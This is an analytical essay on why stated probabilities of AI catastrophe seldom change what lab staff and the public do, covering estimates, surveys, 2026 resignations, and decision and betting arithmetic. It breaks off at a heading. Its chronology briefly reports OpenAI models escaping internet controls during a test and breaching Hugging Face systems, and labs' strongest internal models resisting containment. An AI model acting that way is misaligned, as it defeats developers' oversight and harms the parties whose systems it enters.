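# Why stated estimates of AI catastrophe often change little in what people do

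## Who gives high estimates of AI catastrophe, and what they have done

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss, caused by artificial intelligence. Some of the people who take this possibility most seriously work at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A stated estimate is the probability someone gives, in public or in answer to a question, that such a catastrophe will happen. People in the field usually call it "p(doom)".

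Stated estimates of 10 percent or more are not rare among these people. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, yet many of those who give such numbers for AI go on doing the work they did before. This may be no fault of theirs, since they may already be doing work that such a risk warrants, or may have no way to lower it. Other possible reasons, such as a failure to feel what the number means, would be worth correcting.

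### The numbers and what they refer to

Public estimates multiplied in the autumn of 2026. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), gathered older figures from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a newer estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his in a video, which Reuters described in a story that The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The highest figure comes from a conference talk by Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, but the source is weaker because EconoTimes, in *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing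 Humanity*, relied on a broadcaster's recording.

| Person | Date | Event | Time span | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | before September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | none reported | 10–20% | Axios |
| Elon Musk | before September 2026 | "the risk", not defined further | none reported | up to 20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 25% | Axios |
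| Evan Hubinger | 8 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | over 10% | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | reported 29 September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | none reported | at least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Alex Turner | 23 October 2026 | AI kills humanity | ten years | one in three | EconoTimes |

The estimates alone don't show who is most pessimistic, because these people were not all estimating the same thing. Amodei's 25 percent covers things going very badly, which could include outcomes that leave most people alive, so someone could consistently accept both his number and Hubinger's. Reporters sometimes describe even one person's estimate in different ways. Axios gives Hinton's range as a chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives the same range as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe".

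The time span matters as much. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent in each decade, provided no catastrophe has happened before then. Over three decades the total chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A person who says "10 percent" for the next decade may therefore hold the same view as a person who says "27 percent" for the next thirty years.

Estimates also differ because people make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do. Turner said of his own figure that "it depends on what we do next". Two people might agree that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if developers keep racing and 5 percent if they slow down. If one thinks a slowdown is 80 percent likely, that person's overall estimate is 12 percent. If the other thinks it is only 20 percent likely, that person's estimate is 33 percent. They disagree only about politics, not the technology,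 but a reader couldn't tell that from the two estimates alone.

These figures are judgments that cannot be checked against past AI catastrophes, because there is no record of any. Axios observed that inside a developer, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The exact number therefore deserves little weight, but it would be a mistake to treat the risk as zero, since being very uncertain whether a technology will kill everyone is different from having found it safe.

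### What surveys of experts found

People who post their estimates online have chosen to speak, so they may not resemble their colleagues. Surveys reach more people, but the larger ones mostly sample published researchers, not staff at AI developers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, notes that the figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that contains it, so the most likely explanation is that the wording of a question, or the choice of who answers it, can change the typical answer by a factor of two.

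Estimates also vary widely around the median. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites an AI Impacts finding that roughly 40 percent of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

Field's own survey went to 1,090 people, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. Although the paper's title includes "P(doom)", its main results are levels of agreement with nine statements, not probabilities. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". The two figures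 add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, and evidently a person can favour concern about these risks without thinking the danger is large.

Asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents averaged 3.57. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of the safety literature. Field takes this to mean that better explanation would help, but the survey can't show whether familiarity leads to concern or the reverse, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The safety group had only about ten people, most of them recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at scientific and technical research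 than the best human scientists, and 42 percent of all respondents thought it was too far away to be worth worrying about, though that figure is probably already out of date.

### From Coxon's resignation to the November reports

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff at the leading developers then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300, perhaps because they looked at different times. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it.

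On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt locked in a race because they believed that no one else would act responsibly. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

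Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. His accusation is thus about the conduct of people who already accept the danger.

Hubinger replied within hours. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic, for all its efforts, still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it wasn't clear the company was heading towards one. He was talking about future systems, and GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something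 similarly bad, and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The companies' leaders mostly did not dispute the danger either. On 13 September, a day after publishing an essay on slowing the pace of AI development, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026) reports the remark in *I Agree With Jacob* and concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Both companies still launched new models that month, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

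Nanda's estimate came at the end of September, in one of the video testimonies that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He called his own figure of at least 10 percent "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, told Reuters of their response, "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'."

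Critics told Axios that the warnings are marketing, meant to raise valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the largest firms. The staff in the Palisade videos denied this, and it fits Coxon badly, since he told Axios that he left before any of his equity had vested. Hall spoke to security specialists for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. One of them, Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits, regards the break-ins so far as security incidents that better practice could address. If he is right, the July breach should raise estimates of extinction risk by less than many insiders think, although Dinaburg declined to predict the future.

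On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported concern about existing systems rather than future ones. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that their employers could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Both claims are insiders' impressions, without counts to support them. The sources were anonymous and the article contains no probabilities, so it is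 evidence of serious doubt among staff but does not show how many share it.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. It is unclear how much Amodei's agreement with Coxon in September affected Anthropic's decisions, but the company had changed at least one schedule by November.

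### What people did about it

Leaving a job is the most visible response, and others did so before Coxon. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about risk. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI a year later, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma published a resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, in February 2026 and announced a period of silence. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether rather than changing employers.

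Others have joined AI developers to work on safety. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's post, and wrote that without more robust alignment he expected superintelligence to lead to a permanent loss of control. Press coverage probably undercounts moves into safety work, because researchers who switch teams within a company seldom make the news.

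Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Nanda spoke publicly and kept their jobs. More than a thousand others signed the July letter, a public act that need not change their daily work. Some people may also prepare privately, for instance by changing where they live or how they save. Such preparation leaves little public trace, so the public cases don't show how common it is.

Many people carry on as before and many decisions do not change, but there are exceptions. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. On 28 August, after its July incident, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But Nolan also reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions.

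It is also harder than it looks to show that an estimate has changed little in what someone does. Hubinger's job did not change after 8 September, but his job is to work on the risk he was estimating. His estimate may have had its effect years earlier, when he chose the field. Comparing a person's conduct just before and just after they state a number would miss this. Stronger evidence comes from people who work on advancing AI capabilities, give a high estimate, and cannot name any decision that would have gone differently at a lower one.

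### The proposed explanations, and how to read the experiments

Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations for such cases. A probability of billions of deaths may produce too little feeling because it brings no particular image to mind. The event may seem distant, and people may picture distant events too abstractly to plan for them. Responsibility may be spread over so many people that each feels little of it. People may gain pay and status by continuing their work. Those more troubled by the risk may leave a company or never apply, leaving it with the people the risk troubles least. People may also get used to a danger that they discuss every day but that has not yet happened.

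Most of the evidence for and against these explanations comes from experiments that compare two groups. Suppose that half of a group of employees read a message with an extinction estimate in it, that the other half read the same message without one, and that everyone then rates their support for delaying a product launch from 0 to 100. The effect size, written *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average:

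*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 20 points and the averages are 54 and 50, *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. Averages of 66 and 50 give a *d* of 0.8, which they call large. Even with a large effect, the two groups' ratings overlap considerably. If the ratings follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.8, a random person who read the estimate would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 71 percent of the time. With a *d* of 0.2, the figure is 56 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected if there were no effect.

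A replication repeats a study with new participants to see whether the result returns. This matters because small studies tend to overestimate effects. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach a *d* of about 0.64 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true effect is 0.2, any study of that size that detects it will give an estimate at least three times too large, and journals have tended to publish studies that detect something. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.09 either way. If a replication of that size finds almost nothing, a small effect may still exist, or a larger one under other conditions, but the original figure is no longer a sound basis for designing a warning or explaining why one failed.

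## Working out what an estimate should change

A 10 percent estimate of AI catastrophe does not tell anyone what to do. A decision needs at least two further numbers: the probability of catastrophe if a person takes one option, and the probability if they take another. These are conditional estimates. If they are equal, the choice makes no difference to the risk, however large the risk is, and other considerations should settle it. If they differ, the value of acting is:

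value of an action = (probability of catastrophe without it − probability with it) × loss − costs

The difference in brackets is leverage, the amount by which one person's or one company's choice changes the probability. Suppose two managers must decide whether to delay a model's launch by six months. The first puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent whether or not the company delays. The second puts it at 5 percent with a prompt launch and 4.9 percent with a delay. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay averts 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million, expected deaths by the second manager's estimates and none by the first's. The second manager therefore has a much stronger reason to delay, despite an overall estimate ten times lower.

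People can also disagree about the overall probability but agree about what to do. In the earlier example, the two people's estimates of 12 and 33 percent differed only because they disagreed about how likely a slowdown was. Both should value a slowdown equally, since each expects it to lower the risk by 35 percentage points (from 40 percent to 5).

The conditional estimates have to describe what a choice would cause. Developers might delay launches mainly when tests reveal something alarming. Catastrophe could then be more likely after delays than after prompt launches, even if delaying reduces the risk. Similarly, people who have just seen a doctor are sicker than average because sick people are more likely to go.

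The overall estimate is an upper limit on how much risk any action can remove. When the estimate is high, some actions might reduce the risk a lot. That is a good reason to look for them, but it doesn't show that any particular person has found one.

### Saving and having children

The overall estimate matters directly for private plans such as saving. How much someone saves has no effect on whether AI kills everyone, but a higher estimate means a lower chance that they will live to use the money.

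We can turn a ten-year estimate into a yearly one by assuming that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *a*, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − *a*)¹⁰. An estimate of 10 percent makes that chance 0.9, so *a* is about 1.05 percent. An estimate of 50 percent gives about 6.7 percent a year.

According to the US Social Security Administration's life tables, a thirty-year-old's chance of dying within a year is roughly one or two in a thousand. The chance is about 1 percent for men near sixty and 6 to 7 percent for men in their early eighties. A thirty-year-old who believes the 10 percent figure therefore believes they face about the same yearly risk as a man of sixty, and men of sixty still save and sign contracts. But a man of sixty can leave his savings to his family, whereas extinction would leave no heirs, so people who save mostly for their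 children have more reason to change their plans.

As an illustration, suppose that savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation and are worth nothing if everyone dies. The 10 percent estimate lowers the expected return to about 3.9 percent, which might justify saving slightly less. The 50 percent estimate lowers it to about minus 2 percent, but someone with this estimate may still have reason to save. They have an even chance of surviving the decade, and would need the money badly if AI had pushed down wages. If they expect AI to make the survivors rich, they have less reason to save. A 50 percent estimate is therefore compatible with saving for a full pension or not saving at all. Only near certainty settles the matter. A 99 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 37 percent a year, which would make it hard to justify starting a pension at thirty.

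For a child born today, the same estimates mean a 90 or 50 percent chance that AI does not kill them before they turn ten. In most societies before modern medicine, close to half of all children died before adulthood, and people still had children. A couple today could reasonably decide either way at those odds, because the decision depends on how much they value a life that may be short, which the estimate doesn't measure. An estimate that includes outcomes in which people survive in terrible conditions is a stronger reason against having children than one that covers only extinction.

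### What one career can do

People have more leverage when their work affects the risk itself. With 8.2 billion people alive, an act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million averts about 8,200 expected deaths. An ordinary employee could plausibly have that much effect, for example if her objection has a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying a launch and the delay would lower the risk by one in a thousand. The first number is her pivotality, the probability that her own choice decides the outcome. Nobody can measure either number to within a factor of ten, so the 8,200 is only a rough indication of scale.

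How much that should change what she does depends on whom she cares about. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at around $13 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million reduction in her own risk of dying is worth about $13 to her, too little to justify an awkward meeting with her manager. If she gives strangers' lives equal weight, the same reduction in everyone's risk is worth as much as saving a small town. Counting future generations would make it worth even more. Two colleagues with the same estimate and the same ability to reduce the risk can therefore behave quite differently without either being confused.

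It is also uncertain whether the effect is good or bad. Safety research can speed up capabilities, for instance because a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell. Some of what a researcher does, good and bad, would also have happened without her, which people in this debate call replaceability. Her net effect is the safety work she adds minus the speed-up she causes, counting only what would not have happened without her. The table uses invented numbers to show how much her net effect can vary.

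| Assumption | Safety work lowers risk by | Others would have done | Speed-up raises risk by | Would have happened anyway | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would replace her | 3 in a million | 0% | 2 in a million | 0% | 8,200 averted |
| The speed-up was coming regardless | 3 in a million | 0% | 2 in a million | 90% | about 23,000 averted |
| Many good applicants want the safety job | 3 in a million | 80% | 2 in a million | 50% | about 3,300 caused |
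| The speed-up is larger | 3 in a million | 0% | 4 in a million | 0% | 8,200 caused |

If the good and the harm a person does at work are equally replaceable, replaceability shrinks the net effect without changing whether it is good or bad. That changes only when one is easier to replace than the other. People often apply the argument to one side only. An engineer who says "if I quit, someone else will train the model" may well be right, but someone else would then also do whatever good he does there, so his staying achieves about as little as his leaving would. His choice mostly affects his own life, including his pay.

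The argument is also weaker for groups. A company might be able to replace any one of a thousand employees within months, but it could not replace all of them at once. The table also leaves out the researcher's other options. If she could avert 20,000 expected deaths elsewhere, she would do better there than in the job that averts 8,200.

### Staying at an AI developer or leaving it

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, written in September 2026 just after he left, Benton (2026) said that many of the safety researchers he knew felt trapped. They feared that less conscientious people would take over if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

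One argument for staying at an AI company is that only employees can study the most capable models before anyone else sees them, publish evidence of danger that outsiders would otherwise lack, and argue from inside against a launch while there is still time to stop it. Commercial success also brings influence. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that this success is extremely useful for shaping policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A job at a company that does harm overall can still be worth taking if the work itself reduces the harm. The usual objection is that most employees mainly add to whatever their employer is already doing, so anyone who claims to be an exception needs a specific reason.

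Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race depends on whether its chance of leading lowers the risk more than the added competition raises it by making everyone hurry. Suppose the risk is 15 percent if a careless developer leads and 10 percent if a careful one does, and the company would have a 40 percent chance of leading. Before counting the hurry, joining lowers the risk from 15 percent to 13. Joining still helps if the hurry adds one point, but does harm if it adds three. Now suppose the problem is so hard that careful leadership lowers the risk only from 50 percent to 48. Joining then lowers the risk by 0.8 points, which is less than the same one-point increase from hurrying, so in this case the more pessimistic person has less reason to stay at the company.

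Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. He writes that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone".

How much Anthropic has sped up the race is therefore central, and one former employee thinks it has done so a great deal. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at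 all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The letter doesn't quantify the acceleration, and nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. But the change in strategy is what one would expect if Anthropic had gradually come to justify more and more by the need to stay ahead.

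Zarkesh also finds a circularity in the argument for staying ahead. Anthropic can justify its speed only if its rivals would do worse, so it has an incentive to think badly of them. Its view of them may still be right, but an employee should check the gap between careful and careless developers against evidence from outside the company, because the whole benefit of joining in the illustration above comes from that gap.

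A lead is also useful only if it leaves enough time for the work planned. CA23 argues that Anthropic's conduct shows it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It also predicts that the lead will be under a month. If that is right, Anthropic would have to do in a few weeks what the field has not managed in years, or persuade competitors to pause too.

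The best-known call to leave came on 8 October, when Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had once believed whatever let him continue the work he loved. He conceded that insiders have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does", and that this is a real reason to stay. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with shipping the next model. He also rejected the claim that the United States must build advanced AI before China, or one American company before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

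An insider could reply that safety work may lower the risk without slowing the race, and that if the most worried people leave, the least worried will make the decisions. Bengio's appeal partly answers the second point, since he wrote to the whole field at once and a large group is much harder to replace than one researcher. He also offered somewhere to go, LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. It had just won commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. That gives him an interest in recruiting, though it also makes leaving more worthwhile for anyone he would hire. His statement that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is less useful, because every option, including resignation, carries some risk, and a person still has to compare them.

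The following month, a coalition attacked the premise that Anthropic is the careful developer. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) just before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff. The organisers also point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and they accuse it of lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

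The signatures are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the signatories don't agree on it. They include Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement also doesn't ask employees to resign. It matters to someone deciding whether to stay because of the broken commitments. An employee who expected Anthropic to pause when its own policy required it should now rely less on that expectation, and should lower their estimate of how much a careful leader would help.

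Zarkesh's letter contains the best evidence that Anthropic will give up speed for safety, and the evidence is stronger because Zarkesh is a critic. Zarkesh credits the company with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Anthropic gave something up to take these steps, so it does sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but the steps are too recent to show whether it would do so when a rival was about to overtake it.

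Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, isn't confident about the right thing to do in such circumstances. But, writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. The argument for staying can therefore be tested in practice, because a company that races only because others do should want a workable limit on everyone, even if it would lose its lead. Zarkesh thinks OpenAI took a step towards such a limit when it published figures on how well its models predict text, without any promise that competitors would follow. Such figures are usually among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI may have chosen a measure that favours it. Even so, Anthropic's staff should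 learn more about its motives from how it responds than from what it says about its rivals.

Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. In his view, antitrust law leaves the companies without legal protection if they agree on restraint, and the public won't demand restraint while it can't see what is happening inside them. If he is right, someone with inside knowledge of a company may have more influence by working outside it.

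On these arguments, the case for staying is weakest for people who mainly advance capabilities, are hard to replace and have no say over launches. It is strongest for safety staff who can point to decisions they have changed. For the many people in between, a high estimate by itself does not support either staying or leaving.

### Whether believers should bet

The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have proposed asking people to bet money on their estimates, as a quicker way to find out whether they mean them. Cowen suggests betting against the stock market, or buying contracts that gain value when prices swing widely. If people won't make such bets, the argument goes, they probably don't believe their own estimates.

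Someone who makes an ordinary bet on extinction can't gain from it, because nobody will be left to pay her if she is right. The sceptic therefore has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Anyone who can get a lower rate from a bank would do better to borrow there, since extinction would cancel that debt too.

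The link to borrowing explains why some economists look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In a standard model of saving:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly probability of extinction + (*γ* × growth rate)

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to die soon, or to be much richer soon, want to spend now, so real interest rates must be higher to persuade them to save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to argue that long-term real rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly.

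That is evidence about what investors believe, but weaker evidence about whether they are right. Normally, better-informed investors correct prices by trading. Someone who correctly expects extinction has little reason to trade on that belief unless she also expects other investors to agree with her before it happens. If she does, she can bet against long-term bonds, which fall in price when interest rates rise. A bond that makes a single inflation-protected payment in thirty years loses about a quarter of its value if the real interest rate rises from 2 to 3 percent. But if other investors notice the danger only at the end, or never, she loses money on the bet even though she was right about extinction.

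The effect of a moderate estimate would also be hard to detect. In this model, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years adds only about one percentage point to the real rate. Long-term real rates in the United States rose by more than two points between 2021 and 2023, largely because the central bank was fighting inflation, so a one-point change could easily be missed.

Betting against AI companies makes even less sense for many people who expect a catastrophe. If AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, it will probably make its developers very valuable first, so a pessimist could hold their shares without contradiction. Refusing to bet on extinction is therefore poor evidence of insincerity. Bets on earlier events, such as a model escaping its developer's controls by a certain date, can pay out and are a fairer test of whether someone's view of the future is accurate.

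### A test for inconsistency

Someone acts inconsistently with an estimate when they pass up an available option that their own conditional estimates and values favour. A few questions about a particular decision will usually show whether they have done this.

1. What are the options, and how likely does the person think catastrophe is under each? If the answers are the same, the person has low leverage. It is worth asking again about what they could do together with colleagues.
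2. What would the safer option cost, and does the person think it worth the price? Someone may accept that resigning would avert thousands of expected deaths and still put their family's income first. Others can object to those values, but the person has not misunderstood the number.
3. If the person says that carrying on lowers the risk, how does it do so, and what would change their mind? A defensible strategy has an answer that events could contradict, for example that the company will have a lead of at least six months to spend on safety.
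4. Do they make the same assumptions about both options? People who call themselves replaceable when they do harm and indispensable when they do good have not yet made the comparison.

Suppose an engineer who makes AI training faster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Her company has offered her a safety job at the same pay. She thinks taking it would lower the risk slightly, says she would enjoy it just as much, and can't name any way her present work makes AI safer. If she stays in her current job, limited influence over the risk, different values and a strategy for making AI safer don't explain her choice well, so it makes sense to ask what else is stopping her.

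## Checking whether the number affects priorities at all

The engineer's 20 percent estimate may be unrelated to how she ranks her priorities. The most direct evidence comes from members of the public, not staff at AI developers, and concerns human extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

### How likely extinction would have to be

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five online studies run between July 2022 and March 2024. The first two had 185 participants in the United States and 143 in China. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction over roughly the next century was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, though the difference could be due to chance. The American figure is close to the 6 percent median in an earlier survey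 of 80 specialists, so these participants were not treating extinction as a remote possibility.

The researchers also asked each person how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. Seventy-one percent of the American participants and 64 percent of the Chinese gave a figure higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standard preventing extinction did not have to come first.

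Yet when asked a different question, 63 percent of the same American group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Since 71 percent said that extinction was not yet likely enough to come first, at least a third of the group must have given both answers. The median American also thought that the world should spend 11 percent of its income on the problem. Few participants can have worked out that this is roughly $12 trillion a year, several times what all countries spend on their armed forces.

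Agreement came easily because people did not have to weigh extinction against other issues. When the researchers had another 251 Americans rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.7 places, compared with the 2.3 expected if everyone had ranked the issues at random, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

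Ninety-two percent of the first American group thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. A slight reduction may not be worth much, though, and the required-likelihood question doesn't ask how much people could reduce the risk. Someone who doubts that more spending would achieve much can sensibly answer 30 percent. Coleman and colleagues mention this possibility and add that some people may care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting future generations.

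### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Study 3 was one of two experiments among the five studies. Half of its 1,000 American participants first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become society's top priority. Then all 1,000 answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The researchers expected that considering the smaller disaster first would make the size of the larger one more apparent. The median answer for the whole world was 9.5 percent among people who had first considered the city and 20 percent among the rest. In the first group, 63 percent required a likelihood higher than their own estimate, compared with 75 percent in the second.

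All participants then rated how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks). The average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it, a difference (*d* = 0.07) that could easily arise by chance. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people do not mainly set their priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be to take priority.

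The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it first appears. The city question moved only about 12 in 100 people past their own bar. If each of those 12 had shifted by a full point on the scale, the average would have risen by 0.12. It rose by 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.18. The experiment can therefore rule out a large response from those people, such as three points each, but it can't rule out a modest response.

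It is also possible that the city question changed participants' answers without making them care more about extinction. A participant who has just demanded a 20 percent risk for one city would look odd demanding the same for the whole world, so she may write a smaller figure just to be consistent.

In Study 4, half of 568 Americans took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, the method of multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. One example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people unless a town prepared. Eighty-five percent of those who took the lesson solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers then told them to apply the method to the remaining questions. Their priorities averaged −0.69, compared with −0.68 for people who had no lesson. The median required likelihood was 20 percent with the lesson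 and 22 percent without it.

The lesson lowered estimates of the chance of extinction, perhaps because practice at estimating made people more careful. The median was 5 percent among those who took it and 12 percent among the rest, yet both groups had the same priorities. This is the closest these studies come to testing whether a stated estimate matters. However, the lesson might have led people to give more weight to enormous losses while the lower estimate led them to give less, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

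Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the method from volcanoes to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. The difference between the two experiments is hard to reconcile with a further suggestion, that priorities are relatively fixed. On what appears to be the same scale, people who received neither the city question nor the lesson averaged +0.54 in Study 3 and −0.68 in Study 4, two months later. That difference is about twelve times as large as the one the city question produced. Everyone in Study 3 had just read about a risk that would kill the entire world population, which may have made extinction seem more pressing, but differences in wording or between the samples could also explain the gap. If the scenario caused it, priorities can change, but the context of a question affects them more than the reasons people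 give.

These participants had probably given extinction little thought, and someone who has worked on AI risk for years may connect her estimate to her priorities much better. The studies make it plausible that a person can hold an estimate without it affecting her priorities, but they don't show how often this happens at AI companies.

### An audience at Harvard

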